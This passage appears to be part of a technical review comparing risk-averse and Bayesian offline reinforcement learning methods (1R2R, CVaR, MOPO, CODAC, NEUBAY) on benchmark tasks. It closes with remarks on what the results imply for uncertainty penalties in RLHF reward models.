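The ordinary D4RL tasks have no randomness, so caution can only help by keeping the policy away from model errors. On the three medium datasets, 1R2R with CVaR scored 74.5, 80.2 and 63.9, an average of 72.9. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.0, 62.8 and 84.1 for MOPO on the newer version of the datasets, an average of 73.3, so there is no clear difference here between the coherent measure and the penalty. Rigter and colleagues list much lower MOPO scores of 42.3, 28.0 and 17.8, but Yu and colleagues published those in 2020 using an earlier version of the datasets.

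Two earlier risk-sensitive methods, ORAAC and CODAC, handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Both learn the distribution of returns and optimise a risk measure on it. ORAAC avoids unfamiliar actions by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, while CODAC lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. On the medium datasets, ORAAC averaged 37.9 and CODAC 70.2, so only ORAAC was far behind 1R2R.

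Removing the reweighting while keeping the ensemble isolates the effect of the risk measure. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several datasets. The score on Hopper medium-replay dropped from about 93 to 55, but the scores on the HalfCheetah and Walker2D medium-replay datasets hardly changed. Risk aversion can therefore limit how much a policy exploits model errors even when outcomes aren't random, though it isn't necessary on every dataset.

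### Stochastic tasks

In the stochastic tasks, the goal was to maximize the average return over the worst 10% of runs. One task was to exchange currency before a deadline at a fluctuating rate, and another was to choose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
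| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

On the currency exchange task, the reweighting doubled the score in the worst runs and lowered the average by a fifth. Replacing the ensemble with a single model made little difference, so most of the benefit came from caution about random exchange rates. The result therefore provides little evidence about reward uncertainty.

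Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes to the Hopper and Walker2D tasks. They compared fewer methods on these tasks, leaving out MOPO. The table shows the worst-10% scores averaged over four tasks for each type of dataset. CQL is a conservative method that lowers the value of unfamiliar actions but has no risk measure.

| Dataset | 1R2R with CVaR | ORAAC | CODAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
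| Medium | 31.2 | 13.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 7.0 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 10.7 | 36.5 | 58.9 |

1R2R was clearly ahead only on the medium-replay datasets, where removing the reweighting reduced its average to 31.2. On the medium-expert datasets, CQL did much better in the worst runs even though it doesn't optimize for them, so avoiding unfamiliar actions can matter more than the risk measure. A second version of 1R2R used the Wang measure, a spectral measure that gives every outcome some weight. It averaged 33.5 over all twelve tasks, compared with 36.9 for the CVaR version. Rigter and colleagues suspect that the weight on good outcomes let over-optimistic predictions into the training data. The results vary so much that the gap is only weak evidence against giving good outcomes some weight.

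None of these tests replaced CVaR with a variance penalty while keeping the rest of the method fixed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) instead kept CVaR fixed and compared two agents that represented uncertainty differently. Both planned a driving route from a dataset that covered ordinary cells of a map well but contained only a few observations of a hazardous one. One used the single best-fitting estimate of the crash probability, and the other used a set of plausible probabilities.

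The agent with the single estimate was unsafe as long as observations of the hazard were scarce, while the other agent avoided the shortcut throughout. If the data contain no crashes, the best-fitting crash probability is zero, so the worst 5% of predicted outcomes look as good as the rest. CVaR can only guard against errors that the agent's representation of uncertainty includes.

### Nine ways to penalise the spread of returns

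Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the variance directly with alternatives in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. Each agent maximised its average return minus λ times one of nine measures of spread. The agents learned online, and the experiments concern the spread of returns under a known reward, so they are indirect evidence about reward uncertainty.

The tasks offered a risky choice and a safe one. They included a maze and a moon-landing game like those in Luo and Delage's experiments, and simulated robots whose rewards were noisy in part of their range.

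The variance and the semivariance did badly throughout and often produced neither a cautious policy nor a good ordinary one. Training uses sampled runs to estimate the effect of a small change in the policy, and when the objective includes the variance, this estimate includes the square of each run's return. A few runs with large returns then dominate the update. Shrinking the rewards doesn't solve this, because it changes the balance between the mean and the variance.

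The most reliable measures were the CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus CVaR, and the Gini deviation, which is half the average difference between two random runs. Mean absolute deviation and the semideviation also did well. In the moon-landing game, agents using any of these four landed on the safe side more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for agents using the standard deviation.

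The successful measures can all produce coherent scores. If λ is at most 1, subtracting λ times the CVaR deviation gives a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, as in Brown and colleagues' method. Subtracting the full Gini deviation gives the expected value of the lower of two random draws, which is a spectral measure. With our three responses, that score is 2 for A and 2.2 for both B and C, so it satisfies monotonicity but doesn't distinguish B from C.

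But coherence does not explain the results. For continuous returns, the mean minus the average distance from the median equals the average of the lower half of returns, which is CVaR at α = 0.5 and therefore coherent. Yet penalizing distance from the median failed to produce clearly cautious policies in the moon-landing game and on one of the robots. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way sampled runs near the median enter the estimate, so the experiments compare training methods as much as risk criteria.

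The instability of the variance also doesn't carry over to the usual penalty in RLHF. That penalty uses the variance across reward models, which is a fixed number for each response, and engineers subtract it from the reward before the policy update. The training algorithm therefore receives an ordinary reward and doesn't have to estimate how the policy affects the variance of its returns.

### A Bayesian alternative to caution

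Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble as a probability distribution over possible environments and maximises the average return across them. The agent also remembers the current run, so it can work out which environment it is in and adapt.

An example with two slot machines illustrates the idea. The dataset shows that the first pays out half the time and contains nothing about the second. An agent with a heavy uncertainty penalty always plays the first. A Bayesian agent tries the second for a while and then keeps whichever seems better.

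Suppose the second machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and that ten plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the cautious agent expects 50 wins. The Bayesian agent expects 2 + 45 = 47 wins if the second machine is bad, 3 fewer than the cautious agent, and 80 if it is good, 30 more. Its average is 63.5.

Removing the penalty from a realistic task brings back the overestimation that the penalty was meant to prevent. NEUBAY limits this overestimation with long simulated runs. It estimates the value of an action as the sum of the simulated rewards plus the estimated value of the state where the run stops. That last term is the main source of overestimation, and longer runs discount it more. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256.

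Long runs are useful only while the model remains accurate, so NEUBAY stops a run when disagreement within the ensemble exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It also keeps the same model throughout each run, since the real environment doesn't change from one step to the next. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes the related criticism that penalties on individual steps overlook uncertainty about the dynamics as a whole.

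On the D4RL robot tasks, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best cautious method. It trailed the best cautious method by more on a second set of robot tasks (64.7 to 73.3). In simulated ant mazes, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other method that also learns a model of the environment. Across all 33 datasets, it achieved the best average score so far on seven, and the margin was statistically significant on three of those.

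### When caution costs more than it saves

Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. The penalty was the standard deviation of the models' predictions, divided by its average over the dataset so that λ would have a similar meaning across datasets. The hand and maze rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
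| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made almost no difference to average scores on the D4RL robots, and a large one did harm everywhere. The comparison somewhat favours no penalty (λ = 0), because the other settings were tuned without one. A suitable penalty still produced large gains on individual datasets, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random, but each dataset needed a different λ.

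The quality and variety of the data help predict which approach will do better. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. If the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it gives up a lot of reward. If it is decent but narrow, most unfamiliar actions are worse, and the models have little basis for predicting their results. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

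The case for dropping the penalty is weaker for learned rewards. NEUBAY's agent observes real states and rewards as it acts, so it can discover that a model was wrong. A language model trained with RLHF usually gets no true reward while it answers, so it can't correct its policy in the same way. The importance of adapting during a run varies by task. Without memory of the run so far, NEUBAY's average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots, but from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes.

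NEUBAY still uses its uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop a simulated run. A stricter stopping threshold made the runs much shorter and cut its D4RL average to 22.5 because the overestimation returned. In RLHF, the reward model usually scores a complete response, so there is no long sequence of simulated rewards to dilute an error in that score. When a policy is trained on the plain mean of several reward models, only the averaging and the KL penalty protect it from such errors.
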